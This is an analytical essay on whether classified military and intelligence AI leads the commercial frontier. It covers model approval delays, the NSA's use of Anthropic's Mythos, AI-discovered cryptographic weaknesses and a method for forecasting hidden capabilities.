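Some models have known dates for both their public release and their arrival on a government network. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies, but the system still needed accreditation. Scientific American reports that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) gives the dates for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified chatbot site.

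| Model and network | Public release | Arrival on the network | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, isolated intelligence cloud | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months |
| Claude, classified networks | March 2023 | Late 2024 | About 20 months |
| Gemini, GenAI.mil (level 5) | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 months |
| Grok, GenAI.mil (level 5) | November 2023 | August 2026 | 33 months |
| ChatGPT, GenAI.mil (level 5) | November 2022 | August 2026 | 45 months |

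These delays measure how long each product line took to arrive, not how old the model was when it did. They also aren't longer for more secret systems. The longest ones are for an unclassified site, and ChatGPT seems to have reached classified users of Maven before it reached GenAI.mil. Contracts and bureaucracy probably explain more of the delay than security does.

Once a company is supplying models, updates can be much faster. An unnamed official told the *Times* that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of a Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. That is one example, chosen by an official defending the department's speed, and the article doesn't give the network's classification level.

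The effect of an approval delay depends on how often companies release new models. Suppose a company releases one every four months. If approval takes one month, classified users have the newest public model three-quarters of the time. If approval takes six months, they are always one or two versions behind.

The commercial frontier also includes models that companies haven't released. If companies test a new model privately for one to six months, and the government then takes a few days to six months to approve it, classified networks are about one to twelve months behind the frontier.

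Having the same model also doesn't mean getting the same work out of it. Kahn told Scientific American in March that the Pentagon used Claude more as a chatbot than as an agent that carries out long tasks on its own. In September an anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official was describing unclassified systems and blamed the difference on missing features, including the ability to build agents. But the Pentagon had claimed in a May press release that GenAI.mil users had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents". Perhaps the Pentagon counted any saved set of instructions as an agent, while the official meant software that can act across several programs.

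### Mythos at the NSA

Some parts of the government get models before the public does. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead of releasing it to everyone, Anthropic gave access to about 40 organisations, and later to 150. The NSA was allowed to use Mythos even though it is part of the Defense Department, which had banned Anthropic's products shortly before the announcement.

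All the accounts of the NSA's use of Mythos rely on anonymous sources. Axios reported it on 19 April, and the *Financial Times* later reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to help, according to CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA*. By August officials were telling the *Times* that the NSA was using Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the American military's networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

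This gave the NSA a lead over the public, but not over the commercial frontier, because Anthropic had the model first. The agency may use the model better than anyone else because it knows more about foreign networks.

Officials' reactions are also some evidence that the NSA had no similar model of its own. One recently departed official told the *Times* that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament", and another said that "panic set in" when the Pentagon realised what it had banned. Suppose a reader initially saw a 10% chance that the NSA already had an equally good secret model. If officials would react this way 20% of the time when the NSA had one and 80% of the time when it didn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.25 and the estimate falls to about 3%. The ratio should perhaps be closer to 1, because officials outside a small compartment wouldn't know about a model hidden inside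 it.

### The weaknesses of December 2026

The clearest recent comparison between companies and a secret agency comes from cryptography. On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It said that "frontier SI companies" (SI stands for "super intelligence") had told the government about discoveries affecting some systems now in use. Sabin (2026) noted that day, in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

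Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the warning as following from Anthropic's paper. But the next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the discovery behind the warning was separate, "new" and "valid", and that his agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that he would not identify the algorithms.

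On 5 December the companies identified themselves in a joint statement. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models "in recent months". They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot calculate the disclosure lag precisely.

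Outsiders had already worked out a good deal. On the day of the NSA's warning, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda looked at which algorithms its detailed advisory told organisations to check for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He had several clues:

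- The list of algorithms to look for covered 256-bit curves but not the larger 384-bit ones.
- It didn't include RSA, the older method based on factoring, and the advisory allowed RSA as a stopgap.
- The NSA now accepted "hybrid" systems that combine old and new cryptography, against its previous advice, which suggested that it was in a hurry.
- The warning credited AI companies and didn't mention any advance in quantum computers, so the attack probably runs on ordinary ones.

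An attack could plausibly work on smaller elliptic curves but not larger ones. An elliptic-curve key is a secret number, and the number of steps in the best published attacks is roughly the square root of the number of possible keys. That is 2¹²⁸ steps for a 256-bit curve and 2¹⁹² for a 384-bit curve, both far too many to carry out. If a hypothetical new attack took only the fourth root, the smaller curve would need 2⁶⁴ steps, which a rich government could manage, while the larger would need 2⁹⁶, about four billion times as many.

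The list is weaker evidence than it looks. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each broad type, so an omission doesn't mean an algorithm is insecure. The agency had also dropped the standard 256-bit curve from its recommendations in 2015, so it could have written much the same list without any discovery. The NSA's hurry is better evidence. So is a *Financial Times* report, summarised in bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), in which two people familiar with the matter said the research had not broken a widely used form of RSA. But according to posts that Tsai (2026) collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had received a briefing, told people to worry about both RSA and elliptic curves, though he may just have been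 cautious. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) agrees with Valsorda about the smaller curves but says it has "*No idea*" how badly the discovery weakens them.

Organisations' actions are also informative. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Doing so is expensive, which makes it more convincing than a warning. Britain left its timetable unchanged, and Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and out of criminals' reach. Both responses would make sense if the attack worked but was very expensive to run.

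For this one discovery, the commercial frontier seems to have been ahead of the secret agencies. Whitehouse, whose centre is part of GCHQ, which hid public-key cryptography for 24 years, called the discovery new. The government presumably knows the details now, so the NSA may have gained a secret advantage in reading intercepted traffic, but that advantage would have come from companies. It may not last, since two companies found the weaknesses separately within months of each other and a third could do the same.

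Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, argues that the NSA already knew of the attack in 2015. When the agency dropped 256-bit elliptic curves that year, it unexpectedly put RSA back on its approved list, at about the same strength as those curves. It also told suppliers who hadn't yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on the switch. The NSA publicly attributed its decision to progress in quantum computing. Wang finds this unconvincing, because quantum computers threaten RSA too and were nowhere near breaking RSA or elliptic curves. He also asks how the NSA could be confident that a brand-new attack wouldn't soon extend to larger curves. If he is right, the NSA had a lead of at least eleven years.

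Wang's theory is probably wrong, but no outsider can rule it out, and IBM and the NSA did keep an attack secret for at least sixteen years. The agency's behaviour in 2015 has a more ordinary explanation, which is that it didn't want suppliers to pay for two changes of system in a row. Wang also counts the NSA's old opposition to hybrid systems as a sign that it knew the curves were weak, but Valsorda thinks its sudden acceptance of hybrids suggests that it had only wanted to keep things simple. Whitehouse could also have avoided the word "new" if he knew it was false, though if the NSA had kept the secret from its closest ally, he might not know.

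### Could a state hide a frontier-scale training programme?

The companies found these weaknesses with models that the public can't use, so a government might hope to train such a model in secret. The estimate below uses round numbers and is probably low for late 2026.

1. **Chips.** Assume 200,000 advanced AI chips, about as many as xAI had in its Memphis data centre in 2025.
2. **Power.** A rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 per chip. Cooling and other equipment raise that to about 2.1. The whole site therefore needs about 420 megawatts, as much as 350,000 American homes.
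3. **Money.** At $40 billion per gigawatt, a typical industry figure, the site costs about $17 billion. That is 16% of everything the United States said it spent on intelligence in fiscal 2024.
4. **Staff.** Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 authors. A leaner programme might manage with several hundred researchers and engineers, but thousands of builders and suppliers would know part of the secret.

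Leaks might not expose such a programme. On Grimes's figures, a secret shared by 5,000 people has an 82% chance of lasting ten years. The bigger threat to its secrecy is that outsiders can detect a site like this without an informant.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) reviews ways to detect a country secretly training large models. Several need no cooperation from that country, including satellite imagery, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Each has weaknesses, because a government can disguise a building or put it underground, generate its own power, or buy chips through front companies.

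The research group Epoch AI already tracks large commercial data centres this way. It combines satellite images with building permits and other documents, and estimates a site's power partly from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so even an underground site has to release that heat somewhere. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, flew a thermal camera over xAI's site in Memphis and found at least 33 gas turbines running, after the city's mayor had said that only 15 were. A foreign intelligence service can do the same.

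Imagery is much worse at showing what the computers are for. *Wired* described the NSA's Utah data centre in 2012, before it opened, but what the centre contains is still secret. With 65 megawatts, it could run only about 30,000 of the chips in this estimate. El Capitan, a government supercomputer for classified work on nuclear weapons, uses around 30 megawatts and appears in public rankings. A 420-megawatt site would need about six times as much power as the Utah centre and fourteen times as much as El Capitan.

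Chip supplies are a weaker check for the United States. Nvidia sells millions of chips a year, and a cloud company could hide an order for 200,000 among its own. Missing researchers might be easier to notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and correctly guessed that the work had become secret. If several hundred leading AI researchers stopped both publishing and changing jobs, their rivals would probably notice.

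A secret American programme on this scale is therefore very unlikely, though secrecy itself is possible. The most likely way to hide one would be to borrow part of an existing commercial data centre. Nothing new would appear in satellite images, and most of the staff could believe they were serving an ordinary customer. But the government would still need a company's computers and probably its researchers, so the programme would be unlikely to put the government ahead of that company.

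Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, would be far easier to hide. Five hundred chips would draw about one megawatt and fit inside an ordinary office building. A team of thirty could use them to adapt a commercial model to intercepted messages or radar signals, and outsiders might never hear of it. If a large secret lead exists in a narrow subject, fine-tuning is one of the likelier explanations.

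### Data, sensors and weapons

Armed forces have data that no company can buy, such as years of drone footage, submarine recordings and intercepted signals. This should give them an advantage in recognising military objects. Using the data to train a better general model is harder. As Mazol complained in September, the Pentagon can't use commercial data centres for this training, so it has apparently not yet done any on a large scale. Secrets are also kept in separate compartments. A model trained on secrets from ten programmes might reveal any of them to a user with access to only one, so officials must either restrict who can use it or train separate, weaker models.

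The results so far fit this picture. In *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026), Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, says that automated target recognition has "really earned its place". But he says suppliers have continually overpromised on automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today". The Air Force's deputy chief information officer praised AI at the same event for helping with personnel and logistics.

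Damchik's remark is good evidence of disappointment within Army intelligence, since officials rarely volunteer that a technology has fallen short. It is weaker evidence about what secret systems elsewhere can do. He called analysis partly an "art", so he may have meant that software shouldn't replace analysts, rather than that someone had tested it and found it couldn't.

The military is ahead in connecting AI to the rest of a force. Maven draws on far more sensors than any company owns, and its users can order a strike from the same screen. But this advantage comes from combining many systems, and the language model may contribute little to it. Kahn said in March that Claude had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. This lead is also hard to measure in years, because almost nobody outside the armed forces is trying to build the same thing.

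### How large could a secret lead be?

The strongest case for a large classified lead is in hacking and codebreaking, not chatbots. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, writes that states have "some of the most advanced and secretive capabilities in the world", with large teams and hidden networks for launching attacks. A company's model may find a flaw in a foreign computer system, but exploiting that flaw for years without being discovered takes experience and access that the company lacks. An agency that combined Mythos with data it had stolen, flaws it had kept secret and its existing footholds could do things that neither Anthropic nor the public could match. This would need only a small team, so a lack of leaks would be very weak evidence against it. The tool that SentinelLABS found this year had stayed hidden for two decades.

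This argument is strong, but it supports a lead in operations, not in AI itself. The agency in the example depends on Anthropic for its model. If Anthropic withdrew it, or a rival company released something better, the agency's advantage would shrink.

Those who think the government is behind can point to the slow approvals, the small known computers and the effort to keep Mythos. Their evidence comes mostly from programmes that officials will discuss, which may be the least impressive ones. That weakens the argument that small secret tools don't exist, but it hardly affects the argument that there is no secret general model, because such a model would need the chips, power and researchers described above.

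The Pentagon also says that it isn't behind. Its officials told the *Times* that the military had kept immediate access to the world's most advanced AI despite the ban on Anthropic. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He led the dispute with Anthropic, so he had a strong motive to say this. Even if he is right, all three are commercial products, so his comparison doesn't show that the military has anything more advanced.

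### China

Only part of this applies to China. American experts told the *Times* that China was perhaps six months or less behind the United States in the most advanced models, but probably years behind in making the chips those models need. If so, China would need an unusually large hidden effort to build a secret system that beats the American commercial frontier.

Procurement notices show that the Chinese army also buys AI from companies, so its general models probably come from them too. It may get them with less delay, because many Chinese models are open. Anyone can download and adapt these models, so the army needs no supplier's permission to put one on a secret network. A dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic is also hard to imagine in China, where a company could hardly refuse the army in public. But there are no dates from which to calculate the delay.

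Hiding a large training programme would be easier for China in some ways, because the state controls land, power and the press, and few officials talk to reporters. But 200,000 advanced chips would be a much larger share of its supply, so Chinese companies would feel the loss. Nobody outside China knows how many chips it has. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into the country in 2024. That is anywhere from 5% of the chips needed for the programme estimated above to enough for all of it.

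The weaknesses in cryptography worry American officials partly because a Chinese company could find them too. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required technology companies to report software flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. It is unclear whether the rules cover a weakness in the underlying mathematics, but a company that found one would be unwise to hide it from the state. Beijing might then keep the discovery secret so that it could use it.

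## Does access to secrets make forecasts more accurate?

Studies have found that access to secrets gives forecasters no clear advantage on ordinary questions about world politics. The right secret can matter a great deal for questions about hidden weapons, since officials with clearances can read about secret AI systems that outsiders can only guess at. But most people with a clearance don't know the relevant secret.

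### The 30% claim

A popular claim is that "superforecasters", talented amateurs using public information, beat intelligence analysts with classified access by 30%. It comes from David Ignatius's November 2013 Washington Post column, *More Chatter Than Needed*. Ignatius wrote that top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average for analysts who could read intercepted messages, and credited this to "a participant in the project". The best-known evidence against the value of secrets therefore rests on an anonymous source. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting, says somebody leaked the result to Ignatius and the agencies never denied it. But their silence is weak evidence, and anyone on the winning team had an obvious reason to spread the news.

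The project was a four-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), it had asked more than 200 questions, on topics such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. Each year it named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams.

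Meanwhile, analysts were answering many of the same questions on a classified prediction market. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as an estimate of its probability. This one used points instead of money. It had thousands of members, and several hundred of them traded regularly.

IARPA staff later compared the two groups on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, using the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Good Judgment's best method scored about 0.15 and the classified market about 0.23, which makes Good Judgment's score 34.7% lower before rounding. Ignatius can't have been reporting that final result, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when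 his column appeared. He may have seen figures from an earlier year.

The two groups also turned individual opinions into a single forecast in very different ways. Good Judgment's best method had three steps:

1. It took the latest forecasts from a selection of its forecasters.
2. It gave more weight to people with a better record, more expertise or better results on psychological tests.
3. It pushed the weighted average towards 0% or 100%.

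The last step, which the classified market lacked, makes sense because forecasters often know different things. If several people with separate evidence each say 70%, their combined evidence probably justifies a higher figure. One simple adjustment is to square the odds, which turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or about 84%.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the consultancy Arb Research by technicalities (a forum username) and Yagudin (2022), separates the forecasters' skill from the method used to combine their forecasts. Good Judgment also ran its own prediction market, which makes a fairer comparison.

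| Group | Information | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | Public | Weighted and adjusted average | About 35% better than the analysts' market |
| Good Judgment | Public | Prediction market | About the same as the analysts' market |
| Good Judgment | Public | Simple average | Notably worse than the analysts' market |
| Intelligence analysts | Public and classified | Prediction market | The baseline |

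When both groups used a market, they were about equally accurate, so much of the gap probably comes from how the forecasts were combined. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a statement that supports this explanation. According to the statement, superforecasters beat the classified market by "25 or 30 percent" and Good Judgment's own market by about as much.

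The analysts may have been weaker forecasters who matched Good Judgment's forecasters only because they had secrets, so the tie doesn't prove that secrets are useless. Good Judgment's forecasters received gift cards for taking part, while some analysts may have treated the market as a game or traded on countries they knew little about. To isolate the value of secrets, an agency would have to give them to a random half of the same group.

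Good Judgment, now a company that sells forecasts, has conceded part of the criticism. Two of its executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, acknowledge that imprecise wording on its website added to the confusion. They say nobody has data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, or a market of superforecasters with the analysts' market. The winning method drew on ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. The company stands by the 34.7% figure for its best methods. It also argues that superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts' market, because a superforecaster market did about as well as the winning method in the tournament's fourth year. That inference is reasonable but indirect, since the questions were different and the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the two methods were equally accurate.

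According to the same reply, Good Judgment was 35–72% more accurate than the four other teams in the tournament. As far as is known, none of those teams had classified access. The analysts' market therefore trailed Good Judgment by no more than the closest of those teams did.

### Secret reports and a secret market

Intelligence analysts normally write reports, and few trade in markets. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 of these reports with those of the classified market. Each report reflected the agreed view of leading experts from several agencies. The analysts and the traders both had access to secrets, so the comparison mainly tested their methods.

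The reports rarely gave numbers, so five experienced analysts, who had not written the reports or traded in the market, read them and estimated the probability that each report implied. This was hard, and on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the estimates differed by at least 50 percentage points.

On average, the reports' implied probabilities were 41.6 percentage points away from the outcome, and the market's were 30.2 points away. The market had newer information, because its questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But its advantage shrank from about 17 points after the shortest delays to less than 2 after the longest, whereas newer information should have made it grow. Both sets of probabilities were too high overall. Events given roughly a 70% chance occurred in only 8 of 24 cases for the reports and 4 of 15 for the market.

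In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) argues that the study may have measured the readers' accuracy instead of the reports'. The readers wrote down their own forecasts before they opened each report, and probably couldn't set them aside while reading. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports (a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers). Five people are very few for a correlation, but a report's apparent accuracy clearly depended a lot on who read it.

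Mandel also found that before seeing the reports, the readers, working alone, were about as accurate as the whole market. Their average Brier score was 0.194, against 0.188 for the market, and it improved to 0.150 after they read the reports.

That improvement of about 23% is the closest these studies come to directly measuring what reading secret reports adds, but it is weak evidence. Stastny and Lehner counted 113 forecasts that improved after reading and 91 that got worse, a difference that could be chance. The readers were already well-informed insiders, and no comparison group spent the same time simply thinking again. The gain also may not have come from the reports' predictions. In 37 cases a reader moved away from what the report implied, and in 32 of those the new forecast was more accurate. Perhaps the reports had good evidence and poor conclusions, though these cases are a small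 part of the data.

### Canada's better record

Canadian analysts did much better by their own measure. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts included numerical probabilities in internal drafts, which made their forecasts easy to score. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074.

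Calibration measures whether events given, say, a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time. The Canadian forecasts were typically about 13 percentage points off. They were too cautious, especially on hard questions and those that mattered most to ministers. Mandel and Barnes found that making the forecasts bolder, for example by changing 75% to 90%, could cut the typical error to under 5 points. They chose this correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones.

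These results show that analysts with access to secrets can forecast well, but they don't show whether the secrets helped, because nobody without a clearance answered the same questions. The analysts also wrote their own questions. One forecast was that two countries were "very unlikely" to start an offensive war within six months, and a careful newspaper reader would probably have agreed. Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were unclear, but counting them as partly right raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

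The American forecasts were overconfident, while the Canadian ones were underconfident. An outsider reading a leaked classified assessment therefore can't correct its forecasts for either error without knowing the record of the office that wrote it.

### Why hidden systems are different

Nearly all the events in these studies were the kind that reach the news. The classified market usually settled its questions from reports by the BBC, Reuters or *The Economist*. If reporters can confirm that a president has lost power, they have usually also covered the protests and party quarrels beforehand, so a forecaster without access to secrets has plenty of evidence to use. Reporters won't announce the error rate of a secret targeting model, and there may be no earlier public evidence about it either.

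Intelligence scholars often distinguish secrets, which someone may already know, from mysteries, which nobody knows yet. For example, engineers may have measured how often a classified model mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher, but even a president doesn't know whether they will lose power next year. Good judgement helps most with mysteries. When the answer is a secret, a mediocre forecaster who has seen the test results will be more accurate than a brilliant one who hasn't.

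Access should therefore matter more for hidden AI than it did in the tournament, but only if it is access to the right compartment. People forecasting a secret system's performance will also find it harder to improve with practice, because they may wait decades to learn whether they were right, while tournament forecasters learned within months.

Access to secrets can't fully answer some questions about secret systems. For example, whether a classified model will still be ahead of the best commercial models in two years depends on what companies build in the meantime, which the programme's engineers may be badly placed to judge.

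### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies badly misjudged how many intercontinental missiles it would soon have. Many politicians, including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The estimates below are from declassified documents.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
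|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 by the middle of 1961 |
| August 1960 | 50–200 by the middle of 1961, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 |

The February 1960 estimate was 35 to 50 times too high. (The 1958 figure was for what the Soviet Union could build, which politicians easily mistook for what it would build.)

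The agencies' experts could read much the same secrets and still disagreed. In August 1960 the Air Force expected 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, the CIA about 150, and the Army and Navy 50. The Air Force wanted money for its own bombers and missiles, and the other two services were competing with it for funds. The services' estimates fit those interests, though that doesn't prove anyone was dishonest.

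The analysts had good secret evidence, from radar and intercepted test signals, that the Soviet missile worked. They knew far less about how many the Soviet Union had deployed, so they relied heavily on what its factories could produce. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. American U-2 spy planes had found few signs of launch sites but had photographed only part of the country, so hundreds could have been hidden elsewhere.

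Satellite photographs supplied the missing information. Corona satellites first returned film in August 1960, and by September 1961 they had photographed much of the territory where analysts expected launch sites. The missile was huge and needed large launch pads and railway lines, so any sites in those areas should have been visible. Not seeing them there was strong evidence that few existed, whereas before the satellites it had been weak evidence because hardly anyone could look. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, also reported that the programme was much smaller than Khrushchev claimed.

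People with clearances were therefore badly wrong for about four years, then roughly right within months of getting the relevant secret. Forecasts of military AI may not get a similar correction, because satellites can count data centres but can't show how well a model works.

### Betting on secrets

In January 2026, a bettor appears to have profited from secret information. Shortly before American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, an account on Polymarket, a public prediction market, staked about $33,000, mainly on his losing power by the end of the month, and made more than $400,000. In April, American prosecutors charged a soldier involved in the operation with using classified information to place the bets. Israeli prosecutors had brought a similar case in February against a military reservist and a civilian over bets on Israeli operations. These are accusations, but they are much better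 documented than the usual suspicions about well-timed bets.

The American case shows the danger of reading too much into a low price. A $33,000 stake that returned well over $400,000 cost less than 8 cents per dollar of winnings. Prices therefore implied that these events had, on average, a chance of under 8%, even while someone who allegedly knew about the raid was buying. An insider who wants to avoid attention will buy too little to move the price close to the true probability.

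A sudden rise is also hard to interpret. If a price jumps from 5% to 15% overnight without any news, the buyer may be an insider or just one confident gambler in a market where few people trade. The jump is best treated as an anonymous tip from someone who has at least risked money on it. If the buyer was instead acting on a newspaper story, a reader who counts both the story and the price as evidence is counting the same source twice.

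Markets will probably reveal more about operations than about technology. An insider can profit from knowing the date of a raid because the raid soon becomes public. A bet on a secret model's error rate could not be settled unless somebody published the figure, and forecasting questions about hidden systems have the same problem.

### The "secret" label

People also tend to use secrecy as a mental shortcut for judging information, thinking better of it simply because it is secret. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested this in three experiments at the University of Colorado Boulder and online.

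In the first experiment, 97 Americans acted as State Department advisers and decided whether to support four foreign politicians. They read one good and one bad fact about each. Some were told that the bad facts were classified and the good ones public, and others were told the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was about half a point lower when the bad facts were labeled secret (2.53) than when the good ones were (3.01), according to a press account of the research, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013).

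The second experiment used two real government papers from the 1990s about a sale of fighter jets from Belarus to Peru. All 56 students read both, but the researchers told each student that only one had been classified. Students rated the National Security Council's paper 8 out of 11 when they thought it had been secret and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public. The average effect across both papers seems to have been smaller. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports overall averages of 7.46 for papers labeled secret and 6.93 for papers labeled public. If those averages cover the same students in two equal groups, the label barely changed the ratings of the other paper, from the State Department.

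In the third experiment, people read a 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan. *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers' article in The New York Times, reports that people who believed the memo had been secret found it more accurate and useful, and thought the officials who relied on it had made a wiser decision.

It is sometimes reasonable to trust information more because it is secret. A government may classify a document because it came from a well-placed spy, and a reader who can't check the facts could take the label as a sign that it is reliable. But governments also classify a great deal by mistake or habit, as the Pentagon admits, so the label should shift an estimate only slightly and shouldn't make a decision look wiser. A news story that cites "a classified assessment" likewise seems more credible than one that cites a public report, even if both rest on the same evidence.

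The participants were students and members of the public, so the size of the effect among professional analysts is uncertain. Ruhl and his co-authors suspect the same bias may hurt forecasts in classified markets, where traders could give too much weight to secret reports and too little to the news. An agency could test this by giving its analysts the same report, with the classification markings removed for half of them.

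## How should forecasts of military AI allow for what is hidden?

Forecasters without access to classified information can still make useful predictions about military AI if they separately estimate when a capability will exist and when the public will learn about it. People often merge the two. Some assume a capability doesn't exist until an official confirms it, which ignores the disclosure lag. Others assume classified systems are a few years ahead of the best public one, but the government doesn't seem to have such a lead in general models.

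The procedure has four steps:

1. Define the capability and the kind of claim. "The military has advanced cyber AI" is too vague to turn out false. "An American agency uses an AI agent that can investigate a network break-in from start to finish without human help" names a user, a task and a standard.
2. Estimate whether the capability exists now. Statisticians call this a nowcast, an estimate of a present fact that they can't observe directly or yet. The commercial frontier is usually the best starting point, because outsiders can date it fairly well. The forecaster then adjusts for how far ahead or behind classified systems of that type tend to be.
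3. Project the estimate forward, allowing for companies' progress and for the time the government takes to approve, buy and install software.
4. Forecast how long the capability will stay hidden once it exists. This depends on how many people use it, how easily an enemy could counter it, and whether the government would gain by revealing it.

### A worked example

Suppose companies will have the agent that investigates break-ins in half a year. The classified version may come half a year earlier (a 25% chance), at the same time (25%) or a year later (50%). The public may get reliable knowledge of it half a year (50%), three years (30%) or ten years (20%) after it exists. These inputs are illustrative. The table shows when the public would find out in each case, in years from now.

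| Classified version arrives | Chance | Public knows, half-year lag (50%) | Public knows, three-year lag (30%) | Public knows, ten-year lag (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 0.5 | 3 | 10 |
| In 0.5 years | 25% | 1 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| In 1.5 years | 50% | 2 | 4.5 | 11.5 |

The chance that the agent exists within one year is 25% + 25% = 50%. The public will know by then only if the lag is the shortest one, which halves the chance to 25%. Under these assumptions, the agent is certain to exist within two years, but the chance of public confirmation by then is only 50%, rising to 80% after five years.

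Silence should lower the estimate a little. If a year passes without confirmation, the forecaster can rule out the cases in which the agent exists and the public would have learned of it, which made up 25% of the original probability. The agent exists in a third of the remaining 75%, so the forecaster should lower the chance that it exists from 50% to 33%.

Changing one input at a time shows what matters most.

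| Change | Exists within 1 year | Exists within 2 years | Confirmed within 1 year | Confirmed within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Companies need a year longer | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Classified version is early 50% of the time and late 25% | 75% | 100% | 38% | 50% |
| Chance of the shortest lag falls from 50% to 20% | 50% | 100% | 10% | 20% |

The companies' date has the biggest effect on whether the agent exists within two years, and the disclosure lag has none. The lag matters most for whether the agent's existence is publicly confirmed in that time. Someone defending a network should therefore put most of their effort into forecasting commercial AI, while someone who wants to predict the news should study how well the government keeps secrets.

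A real forecast should allow for the chance that the agency never gets the agent. In the example, the probability that the agent exists reaches 100% only because the inputs set that chance to zero. If it were 20%, the two-year figures would fall to 80% and 40%.

The results also depend on exact dates. If the shortest lag is seven months instead of six, the chance of confirmation within two years drops from 50% to 25%, because half of the successful cases fell exactly on the deadline. Spreading each input over a range of dates avoids this sensitivity.

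An agency's lead over industry and the lag in the public record may not be independent, since an agency that is ahead has more to hide. If an early version had only a 20% chance of becoming public quickly, the chance of confirmation within one year would fall from 25% to 17.5%.

### Recent programmes that nobody has reported yet

The nowcast may also need a correction for recent events. Health agencies have a milder form of this problem. Their newest figures always look too low because some of last week's infections haven't reached the database yet. According to *Nowcast-It*, a guide for epidemiologists, actuaries developed one common correction to estimate insurance claims, and statisticians later applied it to AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19.

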